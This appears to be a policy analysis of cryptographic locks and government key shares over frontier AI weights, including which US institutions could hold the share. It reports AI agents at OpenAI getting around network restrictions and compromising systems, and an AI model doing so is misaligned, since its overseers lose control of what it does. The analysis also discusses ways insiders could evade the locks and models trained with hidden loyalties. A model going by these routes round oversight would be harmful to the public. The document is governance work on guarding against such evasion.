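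Model size is another obstacle. The trial ran on a single H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. A two-terabyte model would need at least 25 such chips just to hold its weights. Trask and colleagues name clusters of enclaves as their next step, but according to the report on the 2024 trial, clusters could leak secrets through the timing of messages between chips.

In both trials, the company also kept usable copies of its model elsewhere, so the evaluator could block a computation in the enclave but couldn't stop the company from running the same model on its other machines. The trials show that two organisations can approve a program together and have an enclave enforce their decision, but they didn't test whether a company could give up every other way of running the model, as a run lock would require.

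### Approval before training, and American plans

Some proposals would require several parties' consent before training begins. Chips would not start a large training run until every required party, or a majority of a set of governments, had signed it cryptographically. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) collects versions of this idea in a review of 20 hardware mechanisms, rating each on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". One version comes from Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which also proposes a US-led allied project to build frontier AI.

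Ansari found no prototype of such a system and gave it the lowest rating, speculative. Nobody has settled who would choose the signatories, how to manage their keys or what should happen when one of them doesn't answer. The last question also applies to a required share. If silence counts as refusal, an understaffed regulator can stop a company by failing to answer, without having decided to refuse.

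This is neither a run lock nor a transfer lock. Once the signatories have approved a training run, they cannot control the weights it produces unless the chips also lock the weights.

The review rates flexHEG-based verification and the use of enclaves to verify work on AI chips one step higher, as needing research and development. For the least mature mechanisms that treaties would need, it cites an estimate of 18 months to four years of development, followed by four more years until enough of the world's chips have them. Counting from April 2026, they would be ready in late 2031 at the earliest. A lock on a handful of American companies could come sooner, because it would only need to cover the chips they use to train and run their strongest models.

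No proposal published in 2026 appears to name a US agency as keyholder. Al Ramiah and colleagues refer only to "a national regulator", and MacAskill would give the American government a share but doesn't specify which office would hold it. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes the administration's new system for AI models as de facto licensing. As of mid-October, the administration had not published the framework, and outsiders did not know which models it covered.

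### Run locks and transfer locks compared

The table sorts the proposals by what they would do if they worked as intended.

| Type | Proposal | Who must consent | Hardware | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run lock | MacAskill's international project | Six of nine founding governments | Unspecified; probably enclaves across many chips | Outline only |
| Run lock | Model splitting | Every party that holds part of the weights | Ordinary chips | Experiments on small models in 2018 |
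| Run lock, for one computation | Enclave trials of 2024 and 2026 | The company and the evaluator | One H100 enclave | Tested, but the company kept other copies |
| Transfer lock | Model locking | A regulator, treaty body or consortium | New or adapted chips that encrypt weights during training | One to five years of research |
| Transfer lock, or run lock if licences expire | FlexHEG chips | Whoever sets the chips' rules, from their owner to a quorum of states | Sealed enclosure with a guarantee processor | Needs research and development |
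| Transfer lock | Leasing a model to an untrusted borrower | The model's custodian | Enclaves on the borrower's machines | Proof of concept |
| Neither | Joint approval of training runs | All of the named parties, or a majority | Chips that refuse unsigned runs | No prototype |

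## What a government veto would stop a lab's leaders from doing

### The case for a veto outside the company

A company's leaders can replace employees who object to their orders, but they can't dismiss the officials who hold a government's key share. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it recommends on the way to seizing power. It lists government oversight and technically enforced terms of service among the safeguards that no leader can remove alone, and a required key share combines elements of both.

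A required share also works before the harm happens. A court can punish an executive for giving away weights, but it can't recover the copies, and an executive whose coup succeeded would have little to fear from courts. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who can halt frontier AI development, argues that control over an irreversible decision is meaningful only if somebody can block or limit that decision beforehand. It says independent evaluators can "look and warn, but not stop". As of October 2026, it had found no frontier company that described anyone outside the company who could stop anything.

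The share could matter even if the government never refused a request. Forethought suggests that leaders might consider seizing power only if they see a clear opportunity, and the lock would remove some opportunities. Leaders with no such plans have a reason to accept the lock, because a rival might win a struggle for power.

### Five acts under each lock

How much a government veto would restrain a lab's leaders depends on what they try to do. This comparison assumes that the lock on the weights works as designed and that the government is willing to refuse. However, leaders might get around the veto by training a replacement model outside the lock or altering the custody system.

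If a chief executive has the weights copied to a private data centre that only a few loyal staff know about, under either lock the copy arrives encrypted and nobody there can use it without the government's share. The weak point of a transfer lock is the list of approved chips. If company staff can add a site to the list, the lock no longer protects against copying to that site.

Both locks also stop leaders from selling or giving usable weights to an ally. But the leaders can instead leave the model where it is and give the ally an account on it with the safeguards switched off. A transfer lock doesn't prevent this, and a run lock helps only if the program that the government approved limits who can log in or keeps a log that the company can't edit.

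A transfer lock does not stop leaders from secretly running a model on the company's own machines, because the approved chips already have the keys and the company can use them without asking permission. The same arrangement makes a transfer lock tolerable for a company, since its researchers can work without waiting for officials.

A run lock stops a lab's leaders from running a secret model, because the model can't start without the government's key share, but they could still use a model the government knows about for a secret task. For example, if officials approve a session on 10,000 chips for software development, the leaders could use 100 of those chips to plan a takeover without sending the government another request.

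A company can reserve its best model for a few insiders by not releasing it, and a veto can't force a release. Under a run lock, officials could refuse further sessions until the company gave other people access, but in the meantime nobody could use the model, even for safety research. The more dependable benefit of a run lock is that the government would have a record that the model exists and of when the company first ran it, whereas under a transfer lock it might never find out.

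Training a model with hidden loyalties is the hardest act to stop. A transfer lock doesn't affect training, but if an army or another customer later wants the model on its own chips, the regulator can hold up delivery while auditors examine it. Under a run lock, the company needs a session to alter an existing model, because training has to decrypt the weights, and it may need another approval to run the result. Officials could use these occasions to demand the training data and code, which Forethought wants auditors to search for secret loyalties. But the audit could miss a well-hidden loyalty, and officials would then have no reason to refuse.

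| Act | Transfer lock | Run lock |
|---|---|---|
| Copying weights to a private site | Stops it, unless the company can approve new sites itself | Stops anyone from running the copy |
| Selling or giving weights to an ally | Stops the transfer of usable weights; misses remote access | Stops the ally from running the weights; records remote access only if the approved program logs users |
| Running a model in secret | Misses it | Stops an undeclared model; misses a secret task in an approved session |
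| Reserving the best model for insiders | Misses it | Records that the model exists; can delay its use but can't force the company to share it |
| Training a model with hidden loyalties | Misses the training; can delay and record delivery to a customer | Delays and records changes to a locked model; misses a loyalty that auditors can't find |

A government would therefore need a run lock to restrain leaders inside their own company, and it would then also have to approve all the company's legitimate use.

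### Approving each session or each version

Suppose a company runs its frontier models on 200 groups of machines, and each group needs a new approval every day. That is 73,000 requests a year. The whole procedure took about half an hour in the 2024 enclave trial. If an official spends half an hour on each request, the work takes 36,500 hours, so the agency needs 23 officials working 1,600 hours a year each.

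A government can easily afford 23 officials, but it would struggle to keep them attentive. Suppose one request a year is part of a plot. Each official handles about 3,200 requests a year and would see a plotter's request once every 23 years on average. If the officials wrongly suspect 1% of the other requests, they raise 730 false alarms a year, each of which interrupts legitimate work. Even if they always catch the plotter's request, only one alarm in 731 is real. Under pressure from the company, the officials would probably start approving everything, or let software do it for them.

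Instead, the agency could approve each version of a model once. With 12 new versions a year, the same 36,500 hours would allow about 3,000 hours per version. Officials could use that time to test the model, question the staff who built it and go through its training data. But the company could use that version for any purpose until the approval expired. If approvals last a year and misuse starts in the first week, it could continue for more than 11 months. With daily sessions, officials who learned of the misuse could end it within a day.

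It is also unclear what should count as a version. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout its training. Testers used to examine mainly the last one, shortly before release. But some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A company that saved a checkpoint every hour for 90 days would have 2,160 of them. Requiring approval for each would again send officials a large number of requests, but requiring it only for the last would let insiders use the others freely.

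A mixed rule looks more workable. Officials would examine each major version in depth, and software would then renew its sessions daily unless an official intervened. Officials could still stop the model within a day, but they would need a reason to act, and they might hesitate even with one. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Swiss financial regulator, which had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had expressed concerns for years, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. They regard a stop authority that nobody has used or tested as "a claim, not a fact". A regulator could run drills, withholding a renewal on a day agreed with the company and checking that the model stops.

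### What a request leaves out

A request would show the official which version the company wants to run, on which chips, for how long and with which program. The enclave's attestation shows that the program is the approved one, but not what people will ask the model to do. An engineer repairing a billing system and an executive working out which generals to approach could use the same program in the same session. The company could state a purpose, but the official could not verify it.

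Officials could insist on seeing everything staff type into the model and everything it produces. For a company that uses AI agents around the clock, these records would be far more than people could read, and they would contain most of the company's secrets.

Even people with full access can take a long time to understand what they see. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an incident at OpenAI between May and July 2026. During internal training and tests, AI agents got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A keyholder renewing sessions daily would have given about 60 approvals in those two months while knowing less than the engineers did.

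### What embedded evaluators can see

Embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside an AI company, could supply some of the information that a request leaves out. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes an arrangement in which they have access comparable to an employee's. They can observe models during training, follow the company's decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to staff.

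On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had started to receive such access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

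METR had far less access earlier, when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for it using only the internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but made no redactions.

The redactions matter more now that METR has access to more information. In November, Anthropic published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR was free to disclose these redactions. A government deciding whether to withhold its share might need the redacted evidence. Even that might not settle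 the decision, since much of it had several plausible interpretations and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what to make of it.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Depending on the task, they can see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the researchers responsible, according to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

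Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week assessment of a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's staff can read the models' raw chains of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it answers. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

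Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups. It also said assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list.

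For a government worried about a company's leaders, the assessments are limited more by what they examine than by how much access the assessors have. In the description Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo will assess whether models could covertly work "against their developers' intentions". A model secretly loyal to the chief executive who ordered it would be doing what one of its developers intended. Apollo's tests might still expose it, because they cover training data and records of training interventions. The other three assessments also examine how models behave and how well OpenAI can monitor them, not what executives use them for. METR's team at Anthropic is better placed because it has broader access, but executives could still hide a plan from it.

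Both companies also let the evaluators in voluntarily. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published in September before Anthropic had announced METR's terms, that METR was too small and too close to the company, and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. A chief executive planning a takeover could end the evaluators' access. If there were also a run lock, though, a government could make its renewals conditional on evaluators keeping that access.

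### A stop authority without a key

Rosenbacke and colleagues want to turn evaluators into supervisors who can halt certain acts. The companies would pay into a common fund run by an independent body, so that no company paid its own supervisors. The supervisors would take a concern to a named senior person at the company, then its board, then the independent body, with a time limit at each step. A person who doesn't report to the chief executive could also stop the company from starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set capability level, or letting AI agents operate outside a sealed test environment. Only the independent body could extend an emergency stop, and the company would have the right to a fast appeal.

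This would partly solve the information problem, because the person with the power to refuse would work alongside people who can see what the company is doing. It is weaker on enforcement. The stop would begin as a contract that takes effect only after a set number of companies have signed. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a contract is least reliable when it is most needed, since a company facing a costly stop could withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad. They expect lasting oversight to need legislation. Even with a law, a supervisor's order works only if the company's staff obey it, whereas a model under a run lock becomes unusable at the end of the session whatever the staff do.

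The three stops would also miss much of what leaders might do. Executives could keep an existing model for themselves, or use it to plan a coup, without starting a large training run, releasing anything or letting an agent out of its test environment. A government share would cover more if supervisors reported to the keyholder and the keyholder could refuse a session for any serious abuse the supervisors found. The supervisors would need an agreement that let them pass on confidential evidence, which a company might want to redact.

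### If leaders and officials collude

A veto is useless against a company's leaders if the official who holds it is on their side. Forethought considers heads of state and military officials likely coup plotters too. They have troops and legal authority and a chief executive has the model, so they might make a bargain. Collusion can also happen without a plot. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that governments depend on the companies they regulate for government operations, and in some cases for investment and taxes. They add that people with the skills to supervise an AI company have often worked for one, or will later. An official who hopes for a job at the company may approve doubtful requests without being asked.

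With a government share, collusion takes two institutions. Without the share, leaders can carry out all five acts using only people they employ. With a run lock, they need outside help for any act the lock would block, and anyone they approach may refuse or report them. If they need two officials and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of going along, the chance of getting both is one in 100. If both officials obey the same superior, the leaders need to win over only that person, and the chance rises back to one in ten.

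Collusion would also leave a record. The agency can sign its contribution to the key, and the attestation shows which program the agency approved and when. An investigator could later establish that the agency had consented, whereas a secret run without a lock might leave only logs that the company's leaders control.

The record is of little use if only the two colluding institutions have it, because they could destroy or classify it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI companies to keep records of their decisions, and propose that secrecy should cover a record's content but never its existence. Three of the four work on tools for reviewing such decisions. For key shares, their rule could mean that a court or legislative committee is automatically notified of every approval, even if the details are secret. This would deter officials who expect to be investigated one day, but not those who expect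 to be in power by then.

The government's key share does not make collusion in the five acts easier, because everyone who could refuse before can still refuse. But it could make those people less watchful. A director or engineer who would have questioned a secret project may assume it is lawful once a government agency has approved it.

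## Who within government would command the share

The official who holds the government's share would usually have a superior who could overrule or dismiss them. Company leaders looking for an accomplice would then need to recruit only the person at the top of that chain of command. A president who wanted to use the share as leverage over a company could likewise overrule or dismiss the official who holds it.

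The United States had no settled chain of command for such decisions in 2026. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, labs, cloud providers, intelligence agencies and White House officials seem to have improvised a procedure when the government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 in June. A law creating a government share would have to name a keyholder. The table compares five candidates under American law as it has stood since June 2026, when the Supreme Court widened the president's power to dismiss officials.

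| Keyholder | Who appoints | Who can dismiss | Who can give orders | Who can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department body | The department, without a Senate vote | The department, in practice also the White House | Commerce secretary, president | Inspector general, congressional committees and auditors |
| National Security Agency | President, with the Senate's consent | President | Defense secretary, president | Inspectors general and intelligence committees, mostly in secret |
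| Multi-member commission | President, with the Senate's consent | President, probably at will | Its own majority; the president through the threat of dismissal | Inspector general, congressional committees and auditors |
| Federal court | President, with the Senate's consent | Congress, by impeachment | Higher courts, by reversing its rulings | Higher courts |
| Committee of Congress | The House or Senate | The same chamber | The same chamber | The same chamber |

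### A body in the Commerce Department

The most likely civilian keyholder is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models that companies submit voluntarily. CAISI is part of NIST, the standards agency within the Commerce Department. An order to a CAISI engineer to contribute or withhold the share could therefore come from CAISI's director, NIST's director, the commerce secretary or the president.

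CAISI's director has little protection. In April 2026 Collin Burns had to leave the post after the White House realised that he had once worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Axios, *Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026). A Commerce spokesperson told Mitchell that NIST's director then became acting director (*SCOOP: Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns*, 2026).

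The White House can apparently also decide what CAISI tells the public. In June, Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that somebody had directed CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of frontier models. In the letter, the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), he asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", and a single senator can do little more than that. If CAISI held the share, Congress might also struggle to find out when and why CAISI had refused a company.

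Important decisions may not reach CAISI. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, personally signed the letter that led Anthropic to take down its Fable and Mythos models in June, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

A long chain of command does give more people the chance to refuse. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered the firing of the special prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than carry out the order. The next official in line fired the prosecutor that evening, but the public saw what Nixon had done. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives a more recent example from South Korea, where several commanders refused orders during the constitutional crisis of 2024. With a key share, there might be nobody left to refuse if software renewed a company's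 sessions and the White House could have the software's settings changed.

### The president's power to dismiss

For most of the last century, Congress's standard way to keep a regulator at some distance from the president was to put several commissioners in charge, give them fixed terms and let the president dismiss them only for good reason. The Supreme Court has now largely closed off this option.

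The Constitution describes how the president appoints senior officials but not how to dismiss them. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Court held that the president could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent, because control over the people who carry out the law is part of executive power. Nine years later, *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) made a large exception. President Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), over policy. The law allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Court upheld that limit, reasoning that the FTC's work was mostly "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" rather than executive. Congress later created many more such agencies.

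The Court later narrowed the exception in *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), which concerned an agency led by a single director whom the president could dismiss only for cause. The Court struck down that protection and recognised only two exceptions to the president's power to dismiss officials, one for expert commissions without substantial executive power and one for junior officers with limited duties and no say over policy.

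In *Trump v. Wilcox* (May 2025), the Supreme Court let the president's dismissal of Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board take effect while her lawsuit continued. The Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire independent agency heads* reported that the Court did not yet overrule *Humphrey's* and that it set the Federal Reserve apart as a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity".

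*Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) settled the matter for the FTC. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the commission's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He did not accuse them of misconduct, but told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for him 6–3 and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's*. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, reasoned that an agency exercises executive power whenever it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties. A keyholder that used a statutory power to stop a company from running its model would fit that description closely.

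Critics dispute the history behind the ruling. The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court's Reckless Hubris* (2026) accuses Roberts of cherry-picking evidence, and Justice Sotomayor, in dissent, predicts "chaos" in the lower courts. But a law that gave an AI commission the FTC's old protections would now probably fail.

### What remains of agency independence

The ruling formally covers only the FTC. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of similar commissions without cause too. Some forms of independence survive, or at least their status is unsettled.

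Congress can still protect people who don't exercise executive power. The Court cited an earlier distinction between the power to sue, which is executive, and powers to investigate and inform, which may merely assist Congress. A protected body could therefore probably inspect the keyholder and report on it, as long as it could not command the share.

The Federal Reserve's governors keep their protection from removal, at least for now. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* explains that in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the government had asked the justices to let it remove a Fed governor while her lawsuit continued. The Congressional Research Service reads the decision as upholding the governors' protection because of the Fed's distinct history. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*,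 describes a narrower ruling that the administration had not let the governor argue her case. A new AI regulator gains little on either reading. The Court traced the Fed's special position to the First and Second Banks of the United States, founded in 1791 and 1816, and an AI regulator has no comparable history.

Junior officers are a more promising possibility. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court did not decide whether the president can directly dismiss an official appointed by a department head. Congress might create a key officer whose only duty is to contribute the share when a company meets written conditions, and allow the secretary to dismiss that officer only for cause. This would slow a president down. But the secretary would still supervise the officer and probably write the conditions, and the president could replace the secretary.

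A badly drafted law could give the president control of a share that Congress meant to keep independent. When the Court strikes down a protection against dismissal, it usually leaves the rest of the law in force, so a commission that lost its protection would keep its share and the president would command the commission. In a separate opinion in *Slaughter*, Justice Gorsuch asked whether Congress would have given independent agencies so much power had it known that presidents would come to control them. For a new share, Congress could settle that question in advance by writing that the commission's authority ends if its protection does. Congress would also have to specify what happens to the share, because the company would be locked out of its own model if the share were required and nobody could use it.

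Rules about how a commission votes may survive better than rules about who can dismiss its members. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a quorum or a supermajority, and a threshold scheme could enforce either. Suppose a commission has five members, at most three from one party, and reconstructing the government's part of the key takes four members' shares. The president's party cannot approve anything alone. If the president dismisses both members of the other party, the remaining three cannot approve anything either, so the president could use dismissals to stop a company's model but not to start it.

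That leaves the president free to paralyse the commission, which is a serious power over a company. The president could also nominate pliable replacements, subject to the Senate's consent. The independence of the cryptography depends on who administers it. If each member's share is stored on a device that opens with the member's login, whoever manages the logins can reassign the share. A member who knew the share itself could continue to use it after dismissal, which would keep the scheme working but leave a private citizen with a government power.

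### White House supervision under Executive Order 14215

A president can direct a commission without dismissing any of its members. In February 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14215, which brought independent regulatory agencies under much of the supervision that already applied to ordinary departments. These agencies must send significant draft regulations to the White House for review and consult it on their priorities. The White House budget director can set performance standards for their heads and adjust how they spend their money. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but not its supervision of banks.

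The order also makes the president's and the attorney general's interpretations of the law binding on everyone in the executive branch. Suppose a law required a commission to withhold its share in cases of "serious abuse". If the attorney general decided that a chief executive's secret project was not serious abuse, the commission's staff could not officially take the opposite view without permission. The president could therefore define the terms on which the commission gave approval without having to ask for a particular approval.

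The review process covers regulations, not individual decisions, so the order would not send each of a company's requests through the White House. Lawyers disagree about whether a president can personally make a decision that Congress has assigned to a named official, or can only fire an official who decides against the president's wishes. After *Slaughter*, the dispute matters less for a keyholder, who would know that they could be fired for refusing.

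### The National Security Agency as keyholder and user

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified American networks, has the strongest technical qualifications. It has managed cryptographic keys for the government for decades, and its staff already have security clearances. It belongs to the Defense Department, and its director is a military officer whom the president nominates and can dismiss. President Trump dismissed the director, General Timothy Haugh, in April 2025 without publicly giving a reason.

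The NSA's director already decides which models count as "covered frontier models" under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The decision follows a classified test of models' hacking abilities, which the order tells several agencies to develop. The commerce secretary, acting through NIST, has only a consulting role in setting up the system. Developers may give the government access to covered models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order authorises no mandatory licensing, so it gives the NSA no veto. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objects in Breaking Defense (2026) that developers can decline to hand over a model but cannot see or contest the test used to label it.

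The NSA also wants to use the models it assesses. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). He did not identify the models already in use, but journalists had reported on one of them for months:

- In April, two sources told Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) that the agency was using Mythos Preview. Its parent department was then arguing in court that Anthropic's tools endangered national security.
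- In June, the Financial Times reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive hacking. Both Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* relay the report, and note that it is unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations.
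- In August, current and former officials told The New York Times that the use was experimental. As Defense One summarises it, the NSA was testing the defences of American military networks and how well the model found weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

These accounts rest mostly on unnamed sources and differ on how far the work had gone, but all describe the NSA as using a frontier model that it might one day have to stop.

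An agency that held a share for a model it also used would have a stake in its own decisions. Suppose the NSA held the required share and learned that the company's chief executive was misusing the model. If the same lock covered the NSA's copy, refusing the next session could interrupt the agency's own operations. Parts of the NSA have lost access to a model before, temporarily losing Mythos 5 during the export-control dispute, according to Defense One. If the agency's copy had a separate lock, the NSA could stop the company and keep using the model. It might also approve doubtful requests from a company that gave it early access, or threaten to delay sessions at one that did not.

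Secrecy would make such a bargain hard to detect. An outsider who knew only that the NSA had approved a session could not tell whether it did so because it found nothing wrong or because it wanted something from the company. The intelligence committees and inspectors general can ask, but Forethought argues that legislatures often lack the access and capacity to oversee the secret parts of government. Inspectors general also lack job security. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night in January 2025.

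The NSA's use of Mythos contrary to its parent department's position could suggest some independence, though a simpler explanation is that it needed the tool. The agency's superiors are becoming more involved in AI policy. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reports that in October Trump put Clayton, who oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, in charge of a new AI task force. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Clayton also took over the White House's wider technology policy discussions.

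The government could use the NSA's skills without letting it decide when to contribute the share. The agency could build and guard the vault, and a civilian body could make that decision. In the 1990s the government planned to divide phone-encryption keys between two escrow agents in different departments for a similar reason. But a president commands both the NSA and the civilian body, so separating them protects against the NSA acting in its own interests but not against the president doing so.

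### Why Congress can't hold the share itself

A committee of Congress would be independent of the president and could include both parties. But two Supreme Court decisions stand in the way.

*INS v. Chadha* (1983) concerned Jagdish Chadha, a student who had stayed in the country after his visa expired. The attorney general suspended his deportation, but the House of Representatives used a power in the immigration law to overrule that decision by its own vote. The Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill through both chambers and presenting it to the president. The ruling ended the "legislative veto", which Congress had written into law nearly 300 times over 50 years. A congressional committee that could block a company's model by withholding a key share would have the same kind of veto.

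Under *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), Congress could not get around this by giving the share to its auditors. Congress had given the comptroller general, who heads its auditing office, the power to determine spending cuts that the president had to carry out. The Court struck this down because Congress could dismiss the comptroller general, and so had kept control of an official who was executing the law. The auditors could still inspect whoever held the share.

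A later case is even closer to a key share. Congress transferred two Washington airports to an airport authority on the condition that a review board of nine members of Congress could veto the authority's major decisions. In *Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority v. Citizens for the Abatement of Aircraft Noise* (1991), the Court found this unconstitutional whether the board's power was executive or legislative. Agents of Congress may not use executive power, and Congress must use legislative power by passing laws.

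Congress can still pass a law requiring the keyholder to notify a committee several days before consenting to an unusual request, such as moving weights to a new site. The committee could not stop the transfer alone, but Congress would have time to hold a hearing or pass a law. Forethought proposes that the government log its own use of AI and use software to flag suspicious behaviour to committees or surveillance courts. The same software could send them the automatic notices of approval described earlier.

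### Judges as keyholders

The president appoints federal judges but cannot dismiss them, and Congress can remove them only by impeachment. This makes a court the most independent of the five candidates, but the Constitution limits federal courts to deciding cases. Judges who approved a company's sessions every day would instead be running a licensing system. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed judges to appoint a special prosecutor, partly because the law did not let them supervise the prosecutor's work.

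Putting a judge on a keyholding board would not solve the problem, because the president could presumably still remove the judge from the board. The chief justice sat on two government boards in the 1790s, and Slaughter's side cited those boards as early examples of independence. Roberts answered that the president could have removed the chief justice from the boards, though not from the Supreme Court.

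Congress could instead create a specialised court outside the regular judiciary, like the Tax Court, whose judges serve fixed terms. *Slaughter* leaves open whether Congress can protect such judges from dismissal. The dissenting justices doubted that the majority's reasoning could consistently allow this protection, so a later ruling might end the independence of a court holding the key share.

A more familiar arrangement leaves the share with an agency and requires a judge's order before the agency can use it. The precedent is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. To tap the phone of a suspected spy in the United States, the government normally applies to a special court of 11 federal judges, whom the chief justice selects for terms of up to seven years. A judge can refuse the application, but only the government can initiate a wiretap.

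The effect of such an order depends on what the judge has to approve. Requiring a judge to approve the agency's consent to each major version of a model would guard against collusion between the agency and the company. Reviewing twelve versions a year would be manageable, unlike reviewing the 73,000 session requests in the earlier example. Requiring a judge to approve refusals would protect the company from an agency that abused its veto. But the agency can refuse by doing nothing, so a judge who rejected a refusal would have to order an official to contribute the share, and the official might not obey. The court could hold a duplicate of the government's share for such cases, so that the company could run its model with help from either the agency or the court.

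Surveillance law also shows that a judge can be a weak check. The court usually hears only the government's side and depends on it for the facts. By the end of 2012 it had rejected about a dozen of more than 30,000 applications. Its defenders point out that the government changes or withdraws weak applications when judges object, so the figure understates the court's influence. A judge in a hearing about a company's weights might hear from both the agency and the company, but if the agency and the company's leaders were colluding, the judge would need somebody else to argue against the request.

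Emergencies are harder to handle with key shares than in surveillance. The attorney general can start an emergency wiretap and apply to the court within seven days, and if the judge refuses, the government has to stop listening. The same procedure could work for an emergency session in a secure enclave, but not for an emergency release of decrypted weights, because the judge could not recall the copies.

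### Dividing the share between branches

The government could also divide its share cryptographically. In the worked example, the government's part of the master key was 8, modulo 17. A dealer could hide it in the line 8 + 3x and give out the line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 11 for an agency, 14 for a court and 0 for a congressional committee. Any two of them could recover the 8, so a president who commanded the agency would need help from the court or the committee.

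But the court and the committee could contribute the government's share against the president's wishes. Under *Slaughter* and *Bowsher*, this would probably count as executing the law without the president. Requiring all three to agree would avoid that objection but would give the committee a veto, which *Chadha* rules out.

Without the committee, the agency could hold 3 and the court 5, which add up to 8. Using the share would then require both the president's agency and a judge. This is the strongest division American law might allow, provided the judge decides a genuine dispute under a clear legal standard. It guards against approvals obtained by presidential pressure but not against refusals, because a president who wanted to shut a company down would only need the agency to withhold its 3.

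Requiring two keyholders would also be less reliable than requiring one. If each holder independently fails to answer on one day in 100, the company would lose about four days a year with a single keyholder and about seven if two must answer. Under the two-of-three rule, it would lose about one day every nine years, but that rule would give Congress a share it probably cannot hold.

Dividing the share between the Commerce Department and the NSA would raise fewer legal questions. An improper order would succeed only if staff at both agencies complied, and staff at either might leak it. But the president can dismiss the heads of both, so neither agency would be independent of the president.

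### Britain and the European Union

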